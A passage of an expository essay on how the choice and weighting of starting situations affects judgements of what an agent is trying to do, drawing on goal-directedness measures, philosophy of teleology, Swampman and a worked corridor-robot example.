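# Which starting situations should count when judging what an agent is trying to do

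## How goals are read from behaviour, and where the starting situation enters

Goal attribution is the claim that something behaves as it does because it is pursuing a particular goal. People say that a falcon is after its prey, that a missile is after an aircraft, or that a thermostat is keeping the room at 20 degrees. Philosophers of science have tried since the 1940s to work out what makes such claims true. More recently, computer scientists have tried to quantify them, partly because many worries about harm from artificial intelligence involve systems that pursue goals. Both groups face the difficulty that any stretch of behaviour fits more than one goal. The natural way to tell the candidates apart is to ask what the system would have done if it had started in a different situation. There are many possible starting situations, and the answer can depend on which of them count and how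 much weight each gets.

A starting situation, or starting state, is the condition of an agent and its surroundings from which an observer watches or imagines the agent's behaviour. The agent's policy is the rule for what it does, or how likely it is to take each action, in every situation, including those it never meets. An observer never sees the whole policy, only what the agent does in the visited states, which are the situations it reaches when it follows its policy from its actual start. What it would do in situations that did not occur is its counterfactual behaviour. To reach one judgement from many pieces of behaviour, the observer has to add them up, and the weights on the different starting situations in that sum form the starting distribution. A utility function states the goal precisely by scoring outcomes, while a reward function scores each step along the way.

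Whether a system is pursuing a goal, which goal it is pursuing, and how well it pursues it are three separate questions. A bad chess player who loses every game is still trying to win. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes the goal as given and treats the first question as a matter of degree, which it calls the system's goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves. The measure compares two predictions of the move. One is a coin flip. The other assumes that the mouse is after the cheese with some level of competence, which the measurer tunes for the best fit, and that it is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much higher the log-probability of the mouse's move is, on average, under the goal-based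 prediction than under the coin flip.

A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that goes to it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. Because the measurer adjusts the competence level, a clumsy agent can still register as having a goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues keep this result for simplicity, though they mention that such cases could be given a minus sign. A high score therefore means that the goal predicts the behaviour, even if the mouse never gets any cheese.

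Placing the cheese on each side half the time is a choice of starting distribution, and the score depends on it. Under this distribution, the same formula gives a score of 0 to a mouse that turns right whatever it sees, because the cheese's position doesn't help predict its move. If the cheese is always on the right, that mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese and goes to it. Its score changes because the starting situations are weighted differently, even though its policy is the same.

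### Plasticity and persistence

The idea that goals can be identified from behaviour across different starts is older than this mathematics. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces it to a loose group of mid-century writers that included Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. They wanted to say what a falcon and a heat-seeking missile have in common without using words such as "purpose" or "intention", and they did so by describing two patterns of behaviour. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for internal or external disturbances that would otherwise divert it from the outcome, at least within a certain range. A falcon is plastic because it will make for nearby prey from anywhere in a grassy field, and persistent because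 it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. The same description covers systems that hold a condition steady, such as the human body keeping itself at 37 degrees in hot and cold weather.

Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) reconstructs Nagel's more formal version, which describes a system by the state of each part that matters for the goal state G. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards G if its other parts respond to such a change so that the system later returns to G, or at least heads back towards it. Some systems can absorb a wide range of primary variations and others only a few, so on this account goal-directedness again comes in degrees.

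Every primary variation is in effect a new starting situation. Braithwaite also understood "initial positions" broadly, to include different environments as well as different places within one environment. So the older account already includes a set of starts, and the degree of goal-directedness grows with the size of that set, but the account has no rule for weighing one start against another. This gap matters for a counterexample that worried Nagel. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back whenever someone nudges it, which looks both plastic and persistent. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the variables describing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. The speed of a steam engine and the spread of its governor's arms are independent until an engineer connects them, whereas the laws of motion fix the forces on the ball jointly. *Teleology* suggests a simpler reply,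 that the ball is goal-directed to a low degree because it "seeks" the bottom only from inside the bowl. That reply seems right, but it works only if starts outside the bowl count, since the ball always returns to the bottom from starts inside it.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both patterns into measurements. Their simplest case is a number line with the goal at zero, where the trial ends as soon as the moving entity arrives. (Zero is then an absorbing state, one that an agent never leaves once it has entered.) Persistence is

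P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G here stands for the number of moves that bring the entity closer to the goal, and R is the share of such moves that chance alone would produce. On an open line R is one half, so a random walker scores about 0 and an entity that runs straight for the goal scores 1. For plasticity they fit a line to the length of the route against the starting distance, over many trials, and take one divided by the slope. A beeline from every distance gives 1, and routes that lengthen faster than the distance give less. Bacteria swimming up a gradient of attractant in a narrow channel had a persistence of only about 0.04 over most of its length, which is a useful reminder of how faint the pursuit of a goal can look move by move.

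Persistence also varies from place to place. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person in a large field who is trying to find a pizza and can smell it only from within ten metres. The person's moves tend towards the pizza inside that circle, but persistence is zero outside it, although the person is trying just as hard. They recommend a separate figure for each ring around the pizza, because it would be unreasonable to lump moves at all distances together. This is sensible as measurement, but anyone who wants a single verdict on whether the person is after the pizza has to combine the figures, and trials that mostly began far from the pizza will give a very different verdict from trials that began near it.

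### When the goal is never reached

All these accounts rely on success. An observer sees a kind of system repeatedly reach the same outcome by various routes, and takes that outcome to be its goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called them "trial and success" theories. Yet much goal-directed behaviour never succeeds. A badly tuned machine may overshoot its target every time and never recover, and people spent lifetimes looking for the philosopher's stone without finding it. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. It is worse than a gap in the definition, because without success, nothing in the behaviour seems to show what it was for.

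In 1963, Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. Tugby gives a similar example: a baby cries at night while his parents sleep through it, and we can't tell from the crying alone whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle.

The writers in this tradition set out to explain goals without notions like intention, so they could not appeal to what the cat intends. A machine's goal can also differ from what its designer intended. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the approach, pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organised to kill people whom its designer never meant to harm. Other writers have proposed that a system's goal is whatever it internally represents as its goal. That may work for a cat, but it is harder to see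 what a thermostat literally represents to itself.

The obvious solution is to consider counterfactual behaviour. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, dodged when it dodged, and pounced. Scheffler has a companion case of a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. Here too a counterfactual seems to determine the goal, since the dog would have left if the door had opened. Tugby thinks this is probably the best hope for an account that explains goals in terms of behaviour. However, philosophers working on dispositions such as fragility have built many counterexamples to conditionals of this form.

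Scheffler saw a problem with this approach. If a bowl of cream had appeared within reach, the cat crouching at the mousehole would have gone for it. This is as true of the cat as the claim that it would have gone for a mouse. If every true statement about what the cat would have pursued gives it a goal, then it was also crouching there to get cream, or anything else that cats like. To conclude that its goal was the mouse and not the cream, we have to count the situations with a mouse and either exclude the one with cream or give it less weight.

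There are reasonable grounds for saying the cat is after a mouse rather than cream. Perhaps mice have come out of this hole before and cream never has. Or perhaps it is a better test to change the hole instead of what comes out of it, and ask whether the cat would have settled there if the place hadn't smelled of mice. Each suggestion gives a reason for counting some starting situations over others, which the bare counterfactual account leaves out.

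Tugby doubts that counterfactuals make it true that a system has a goal. He explores the opposite view, on which goal-directedness is a real property of the system and the counterfactuals hold because of it. This would solve the metaphysical problem of failure, since the cat would have its goal whether or not a mouse ever came. But it gives an observer little help, because they still have to infer the property from what the cat does and would do, and still have to decide about the cream. Later accounts have also tried to allow for failure in the definition itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, still require compensation for disturbances and add that the action must end in an appropriate way, through success, continued trying or "coherent abandonment" of the goal. Telling coherent abandonment from mere stopping presumably takes more hypotheticals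 of the same sort.

### Why some restriction is needed

An observer might hope to stay neutral by counting every situation there is and asking only whether some goal or other fits the behaviour in all of them. This turns out to be far too easy. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far and let a be an action. Define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent's policy does after h, and 0 otherwise.

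The agent collects 1 from U at every step, and any other course of action would collect less, so the agent maximises U perfectly. The same construction works for any policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. If a utility function assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches, the creature maximises it perfectly.

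*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out an argument that the AI researcher Rohin Shah built on this observation: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between goals and the theorems about rational choice that Shah was discussing.

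The contrived function is useless because it only restates the policy, so an observer has to know what the agent does in a situation before the function can "predict" it. Since it fits the behaviour in every situation, no choice of starting distribution can count against it. The goals themselves have to be restricted first, usually by preferring simple ones. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), count the reward functions for which a policy is optimal and favour simpler functions, for instance by controlling what share of states carries any reward. They note that real agents are never exactly optimal for anything interesting, so they propose to include policies whose expected reward falls within some tolerance ε of the best possible.

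With that tolerance, the starting situations matter again. Expected reward is an average over starts, so a policy can come within ε of the best while doing something disastrous from a start that carries little weight. Restricting the goals removes the absurd candidates, but the choice among the sensible ones can still depend on how the starts are weighted.

### A corridor with two exits

For example, a robot moves along a corridor of six cells in a row. Cell 1 is a pit and cell 6 is a charger, and the run ends once the robot is in either. The robot's policy is to move left from cell 2 and right from cells 3, 4 and 5.

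One simple candidate goal is "reach the charger", which predicts a move right from every cell. Another is "reach the nearest exit", where both the pit and the charger count as exits. Cell 3 is two steps from the pit and three from the charger, so this goal predicts a move left from cells 2 and 3 and a move right from cells 4 and 5.

| Starting cell | What the robot does | "Reach the charger" predicts | "Reach the nearest exit" predicts |
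|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | right | left |
| 3 | right | right | left |
| 4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | right |

Each goal mispredicts the robot's first move from one of the four starting cells. Let w(2), w(3), w(4) and w(5) be the weights on those cells, adding up to 1, and score each goal by the total weight of the cells where it predicts the move correctly. The charger goal scores w(3) + w(4) + w(5), which is 1 − w(2). The exit goal scores w(2) + w(4) + w(5), which is 1 − w(3). The charger goal therefore wins if w(3) is larger than w(2), and the exit goal wins if it is smaller. Weight on cells 4 and 5 leaves less for cells 2 and 3 but adds equally to both scores. With equal weights, the goals tie at three quarters. With w(2) = 0.1 and w(3) = 0.3, the charger goal wins by 0.9 to 0.7. Swapping those two weights makes the exit goal win by the same margin, even though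 the robot's behaviour is the same.

Suppose the robot's owner always switches it on in cell 4. It goes to 5, then to 6, and stops. Both goals predict every move, so both score 1. More runs from cell 4 would not help, because the robot never visits the two cells where its behaviour would distinguish the goals. The goal is therefore not identifiable on this evidence, meaning that the available behaviour is not enough to single it out.

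Scoring each goal by where the run ends, that is, by whether the robot reached the charger or the exit nearest its start, gives the same totals as scoring only the first move. Scoring the share of correctly predicted moves along the whole path changes the totals, but the weights on cells 2 and 3 are still the only ones that matter. From cell 3 the robot makes three moves to the right, and the exit goal mispredicts only the first, so the exit goal's total becomes 1 − w(3)/3 and it wins under equal weights. The verdict under Xu and Rivera's tolerance also depends on the weights. If the charger is worth 1 and everything else 0, the robot's expected reward is 1 − w(2) out of a possible 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 counts it as a near-optimal seeker of the charger whenever w(2) is at most 0.1.

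Neither goal fits the robot's behaviour in all four cells, but a goal that weighs the charger's value against the distance to it does. Suppose each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, and reaching the charger is worth d more than reaching the pit. From cell 2, the charger is three steps further away than the pit, so going right is better only if d is above 3. From cell 3, it is one step further, so going right is better if d is above 1. From cells 4 and 5, the charger is nearer, and going right is better for any d above −1. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal for any d between 1 and 3. It prefers the charger, but not enough to walk four steps to it when the pit is one step away. "Reach the nearest exit" corresponds to d = 0, and "reach the charger" to a very large d.

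This objection is fair, but it mostly moves the problem elsewhere. The extra number d is needed only because of what happens in cells 2 and 3. An observer who has seen the robot start only from cell 4 learns that d is above −1, which is consistent with all three stories. The robot may also be trying to reach the charger and simply malfunctioning in cell 2. Because that cell is one step from the robot's destruction, someone might consider it either the most informative place in the corridor or the least representative. It is then hard to separate which goal the robot has from how well it pursues that goal, and the policy alone does not determine where to draw the line.

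There are four main views about where the weights should come from. The first counts only the situations the agent has actually met, in proportion to how often it met them. For the robot switched on in cell 4, this means accepting the tie. The second counts every possible situation and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, a weighting known as a simplicity prior. The third leaves the choice to the observer, who builds situations, called probes, in which the rival goals would lead to different behaviour. Here, the observer would put the robot in cells 2 and 3. The fourth holds that the right weights depend on the question someone is asking, so an owner should weight cell 2 heavily if they plan to start the robot next to the pit, and can ignore it if they never will.

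## The view that only situations the agent has actually met should count

People who count only situations the agent has met accept that the two goals tie for the robot that always starts in cell 4, and they have two good arguments. The first is that the owner has a record of what the robot does in cells 4 and 5, but can only guess what it would do in cells 2 and 3 until it starts there. Going beyond the record takes strong assumptions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design the environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

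The other argument is about where behaviour comes from. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen carry tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts this case, which the philosopher Fred Dretske used in 1986. It would be odd to conclude that the bacteria had been trying to reach the magnet, or to die. Presumably their ancestors never met a bar magnet, and natural selection preserved the response because of what it did in open water. Their behaviour near a bar magnet is a side effect, and it seems wrong to give it the same weight as the behaviour that selection favoured.

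The situations an agent has "met" can mean those it has been in itself, those in which learning adjusted its policy during training, or those its ancestors met and survived as its kind was selected. A bacterium next to a bar magnet has met one itself, though its ancestors never did. A trained system's policy changes throughout training, so a record from early on describes a policy the system no longer has.

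The two arguments support counting different histories. The argument from evidence supports counting the agent's own past, because that is what an observer can record. The argument from origins supports counting training or selection, because those processes produced the behaviour. Neither history guarantees a clear answer about what the agent is trying to do. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare.

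### Scoring an agent on the path it takes

MacDermott and colleagues built the restriction to met situations into their measure, whose full name is maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy here means the randomness of a policy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Posit a utility function. For the mouse, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. Take every level of average utility that some policy could earn. For each level, find the policy that earns exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible.
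3. Let the agent act, and note the log-probability that each of these policies gave to its moves. Subtract the log-probability that a uniformly random guess would have given them.
4. Add up the differences over all the decisions in a run, average over runs, and keep the total for whichever policy predicts best.

The policies in step 2 form one family, and a single number β picks out each member. When there is only one decision, a member takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the utility to expect from that action). At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows the best action becomes nearly certain, and a negative β gives a policy that avoids the goal. When there are several decisions, the utility to expect includes what happens later, which an algorithm works out backwards from the last step. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

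score(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ],

where D is the agent's choice, S is the situation in which it chooses, and n is the number of options it has there.

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The member of the family that predicts it best earns the same average and has β = ln 2, which gives odds of exp(ln 2) to exp(−ln 2), or 2 to ½, of going to the cheese. That is 80 per cent. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin flip's is −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that never misses, the best β is infinite and the log-probability is 0, so the score is 0.69, the maximum. Missing the cheese one time in five therefore lowers the score by nearly three quarters. The size of the reward makes no difference, because if cheese were worth 100 instead of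 1, a smaller β would produce the same policies.

The starting situation enters through E_π, an average over the situations the agent reaches, weighted by how often it reaches them. An observer can estimate this average from recordings of the agent, but step 2 also depends on what other policies would have earned in the same environment. So even this measure relies on some facts about what would have happened, though these concern the environment and not what the agent would have done elsewhere.

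MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. A wind blows it one extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time, both for the true reward and for the best predictor of the policy that a neural network could find.

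| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets larger, the score for the true reward mostly falls, though it rises a little at four squares. A larger goal is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best reward found stays high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the network's reward scores lower than the true one, which can happen because the search may stop before finding the best candidate.

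The nearest squares are those closest to the top left corner, though. An optimal agent that started in the bottom right would head for different ones. The narrower goal predicts better partly because the agent always starts in the same place. Anyone who concluded that the agent cared only about those squares would be wrong about what it does when it starts elsewhere.

The other experiment made the agent move at random a fixed share of the time. With 10 per cent random moves, the true reward scored 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy, while the best reward found still scored 26.1. At 50 per cent, the true reward scored 0.20 and the best reward found scored 2.9. At 90 per cent, both were below 0.1. The steep early drop probably comes from the cliff. A few random steps next to it lose a lot of reward, which lowers the agent's average. The policy in the family with the same low average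 is erratic everywhere, so it predicts the agent's mostly excellent moves badly, and this lowers the score for the whole route.

### Two rooms

MacDermott and colleagues point out that averaging over visited states can give two almost identical policies arbitrarily different scores if they take different actions at the start and so spend their time in different states.

Suppose an agent enters either the east room or the west room of a building. Each room contains ten two-way choices, each with a right answer worth one point. The agent would always answer correctly in the east room and flip a coin in the west room. Both rooms offer the same number of points, so knowing that an agent wants points doesn't help predict which room it enters, and this first move adds nothing to the score. An agent that goes east scores 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, while one that goes west scores 0, or close to it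 in a finite sample. Their policies differ at only one decision out of 21. The gap between their scores would grow without limit as more choices were added to each room.

An agent that enters each room half the time scores 10 × (0.693 − 0.562), or about 1.3, rather than halfway between the two. One value of β has to cover both rooms, and this agent answers correctly 75 per cent of the time overall, so it scores as if it were moderately competent everywhere. If it goes east nine times in ten, it scores about 4.9. The most useful description of the agent is that it collects points in one room and not in the other, but no score on this scale corresponds to that description.

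Someone who counts only situations the agent has met can reply that the score of 0 is correct. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading the measure as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, and an agent that has only been in the west room has given no evidence. This is reasonable, but it makes the score a poor guide to what the agent will do if somebody closes the west room. Whether 0 is correct also depends on which part of the agent's history counts. If the agent learned its habits in the east room and then moved to the west room for good, the score is 6.9 when we count the situations it met in training and 0 when we count only those in its recent past.

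To fix this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest scoring the agent under deliberate changes to its environment. A true goal would still predict the agent's behaviour after such changes, while a spurious one would not. They left this to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a version since. Related measures deal with other problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* compares how likely a policy is under a more and a less goal-directed way of generating policies. Since a policy covers every situation, this measure no longer counts only those the agent has met. A 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimates what an agent is capable of and then how fully it uses that ability for a task. This helps to separate trying from succeeding but does not settle how to weight the rooms.

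Later criticism has made the dependence on circumstances look more serious. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) put the mouse in a grid without any cheese. An observer then can't tell wandering from looking for cheese, and the measure gives 0 to every possible behaviour. They also ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or go for cheese in another grid. Without answers, an observer can't tell whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply not being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The empty grid isn't enough to support that conclusion, since 0 is a fair score when the record contains no evidence. Their questions about the other pieces of cheese are harder to answer, because each concerns a situation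 that the mouse may never have met.

### Purposes fixed by selection

Philosophers of biology have a version of this view that doesn't depend on the individual's own record. On "etiological" theories, what a thing is for depends on the history that explains why it is there. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X being there, and X is there because it results in Z. This is too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but that is not what the grip is for. Later writers therefore required a history of selection. In 1991, Karen Neander defined the function of a body part as whatever parts of that type did that both helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

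This definition counts the situations in which the part did something that helped, even if they were rare. The measure for the mouse instead counts all the situations the ancestors met, in proportion to how often they met them. Under this definition, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands were selected for doing so. The definition also helps explain Scheffler's cat at the mousehole. If crouching at holes spread among cats because it helped them catch mice, the crouching is for catching mice, even if this cat never catches one and would have left for a bowl of cream.

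Even so, it matters which part of the history counts. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks flippers are for flying. "Modern history" versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection. Other versions include kinds of selection besides natural selection. David Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning, while Justin Garson proposes that the selective retention of connections in the brain could count. On these versions, training can give an agent purposes much as ancestry does.

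The bacteria pose a harder problem. Dretske noticed that the function of their magnets could be to indicate either oxygen-free sediment or magnetic north. Bacteria that follow a bar magnet are making a mistake if the function is to indicate sediment, but not if it is to indicate north. We can't tell which it is from the history of selection, because the magnets helped the bacteria's ancestors find sediment by responding to the magnetic field, and north and the sediment lay in the same direction whenever that response was useful. This is the same tie as in the robot's corridor, and a longer history of the same kind would not break it.

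Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing, so that they would have the thing itself in common and not one signal of it. Barry Loewer objected that a creature has learned only a finite number of signals by the time it dies. Dretske could reply by counting the ways it might have learned, but then situations that never happened would count again.

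Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that anyone who appeals to hypothetical situations needs to appeal to history anyway. Her topic is what makes a thought refer to one thing rather than another, but the argument applies to goals as well. Suppose someone says that a man's thoughts are about his wife because he would recognise her in various circumstances. These have to include more than the actual circumstances, since he may never see her again or may mistake someone else for her, but they can't include every possible one, since in some she wears a disguise designed to fool him. Millikan asks for a rule that picks out the right set, and rejects the obvious candidates. If the rule admits only things that actually exist but lets them move, a lookalike in Australia could turn up next door and fool him. If the rule lets him wear glasses, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also let him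 use an electron microscope and its manual.

Millikan objects to counting only "normal conditions", because conditions are normal only relative to some group. If the group is human beings, normal conditions include air at about one atmosphere and daylight for part of each day. A magicians' convention can meet these conditions and still be a bad place to find out what someone can recognise. Individuals also differ, because they have trained their eyes and ears in different surroundings. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam could not. She concludes that the rule for choosing situations has to depend on history, but she doesn't believe that averages of any kind will provide it. Her argument therefore supports using history to choose the situations, but counts against simply weighting them by how often they occurred.

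### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known test of such views in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy moves into his house and seems to go on writing philosophy. Davidson thought that this Swampman would mean nothing by its words, because it had never encountered the things they were supposed to be about. In 1984, Millikan had reached a similar conclusion about an accidental double, but because it had no evolutionary history.

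Many people think instead that Swampman surely wants to get to the house, so purposes can't depend on history. *Teleosemantic* theories hold that functions of this kind determine what thoughts are about, and most of them derive those functions from past selection. In an informal survey for *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, colleagues who rejected such theories gave Swampman as their most important reason.

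Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, reports that many philosophers regard Millikan's reply as conclusive. Her reply relies on what she calls real kinds, which are groups where there is a good reason why studying some members is a reliable way to learn about others. Human beings form such a group because they copy their genes from a common stock and face similar pressures. Davidson and Swampman form another because they have the same physical structure, but that doesn't make Swampman a member of the human group. His only connection to human beings in general is his resemblance to one of them, so a science of human psychology applies to him no more than to any other physical object. Nothing in him works properly or improperly either. Millikan's example is that feeding cannibals would be no less a function of his brain than thought is.

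Papineau replies that the theory is an empirical claim about what purposes are, like the claim that water is H₂O. People can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, and this doesn't refute the chemistry. Dretske compares Swampman to a chance duplicate of his own car, a Toyota Tercel, in which the dial that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel. A gauge like that in a real Tercel would be broken, but the duplicate's dial isn't broken, because nobody made it to show anything.

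These replies defend the theory well as an account of what purposes are, but they help less with predicting what Swampman will do next. Millikan accepts that, at the moment Swampman appears, inferences from Davidson's observable properties to Swampman's would succeed. An observer who assumed that Swampman had Davidson's plans would therefore correctly predict that he was about to walk to the house. For prediction, history matters as evidence about the agent's present policy, and a complete description of the agent's body would serve just as well. Explaining why the policy exists, or judging whether the agent is malfunctioning, does require the history itself.

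### When nobody saw the past

Often an observer has neither the history nor a description of the agent's insides, and sees only where the agent is now. To count met situations, they first have to work out which ones it met. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, treat this as a problem in probability. Let x be the state in the snapshot, g a possible goal and s a possible starting state. The probability of each goal is then

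P(g | x) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(s) × P(path | s, g) / length of path,

where the sum runs over all starting states and all paths from s to g that pass through x. A path is more probable if its steps are sensible ways of getting to g. The division by length reflects the assumption that the snapshot was equally likely to catch the agent at any point on its way.

P(s) is a starting distribution, and the goal we infer can depend on it. For example, a straight street has a house at the west end with a café next to it, and a station at the east end with a library next to it. Someone is standing in the middle, taking the shortest route to either the café or the library. If they came from the house, they have already passed the café and must be going to the library. If they came from the station, they must be going to the café. The two paths have the same length, so if both goals were equally likely beforehand,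 the person's position alone favours neither, and the probability that they are going to the library equals the probability that they came from the house.

The assumed length of the past can also matter. A 2019 method by Rohin Shah and colleagues assumed that the agent had been acting for a fixed time before the snapshot. Chandra and colleagues describe its results as highly sensitive to the time chosen, and they average over pasts of every length instead. An earlier method simulated agents from possible starts and discarded every path that missed the observed state, which took over 300,000 simulated paths per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues get comparable results with ten paths by tracing them backwards from the observed state, as graphics software traces light backwards from a camera.

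Three studies, each with 200 participants recruited online, compared the method with human judgement. In the first, people saw an agent in a grid and judged which of three gems it was after, when it could have started anywhere. In the second, locked doors stood between the agent and the gems, so people had to work out why it might be fetching a key. In the third, someone had been spelling a word with lettered blocks when an interruption, such as a fire alarm, made them leave. Participants judged which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. The method's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three studies. This is evidence about how people attribute goals, but it doesn't show that they attribute them correctly.

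Chandra and colleagues left out some squares of the grid with doors, such as those far from the doors when the agent already held a key, because a sensible agent would have had no reason to go there. They had found that repeated questions about such squares confused participants about the task. The close match between people and the method therefore covers only situations that an agent could plausibly have reached while pursuing one of its goals.

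## The view that all possible situations count, weighted by simplicity

An observer who counts only the situations the corridor robot meets learns nothing about the two cells it never visits. The opposite approach counts every situation the robot could start in. Most theorists who take this approach assume they know the agent's whole policy, and ask how to judge what the agent is trying to do from that complete evidence.

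### Equal weights

The simplest rule gives every starting situation the same weight. An observer scores a goal by taking all the starts from which the agent could reach it and calculating the share from which the agent does. For the corridor robot, "reach the charger" scores three quarters, as before. "Reach either exit" scores 1, because the robot always reaches one of them. A robot that moved at random would also reach an exit eventually, so a sensible score has to subtract something for goals that are easy to reach by accident.

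A closely related definition covers optimisation in general. A system optimises if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the current guess with 1.7 halfway through, the program still converges on the right answer. This is the older idea of plasticity and persistence, except that persistence doesn't need a separate condition. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it another start from which it reaches the target.

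However, the size of the basin depends on how the observer describes the system. A program that only sets an 8-bit variable to 0 takes 256 starting configurations to a single final one. With a 64-bit variable, it takes about 18 quintillion to one, but the program is no better at anything. An observer can enlarge the basin of any system in the same way, by adding dummy switches to the description and stipulating that they all return to 0 at every step. Each switch doubles the number of starting configurations and leaves the target set the same size.

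Equal weights on starting situations have the same weakness. Suppose a more detailed map of the corridor divides cell 2 into ten positions and leaves the other cells whole. There are now thirteen starts, and the robot heads for the pit from ten of them. "Reach the charger" falls from 3/4 to 3/13, while "reach the nearest exit" rises from 3/4 to 12/13.

A natural response is to choose the simplest description. This leaves out switches that do nothing, since they make the description longer, and it counts against a map that divides one cell but not its neighbours, since the uneven division takes extra lines to describe. This deals with the extreme cases, but two observers can still disagree about which description is simplest, and it matters how much they can disagree.

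### Measuring simplicity

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x on some reference computer. A simplicity prior gives x a weight of 2^−K(x), so each extra bit halves the weight. The reference computer has to be a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program, but there are infinitely many of these, and they can give different values of K. The invariance theorem limits the difference between any two machines to a constant, though the constant can be arbitrarily large depending on the machines. The limit exists because a program written for one machine will run on the other with a translator added, and the same translator works for every x.

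Such a prior can put weights on starting situations, on environments (the rules by which the surroundings respond to the agent) or on goals. A weight on a goal expresses how plausible the goal is before anyone has seen the agent act, and evidence can override it. A weight on a starting situation or an environment determines how much the agent's behaviour there counts in judging what it is trying to do, and nothing the agent does could show that this weight was wrong.

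Suppose the description of a starting cell in the corridor gets one bit longer for each step away from some landmark. The weights are then in the proportions 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the verdict depends on which landmark is chosen.

| Landmark | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | "Reach the charger" | "Reach the nearest exit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 1/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 | 14/15 | 13/15 |
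| Pit | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 | 7/15 | 11/15 |

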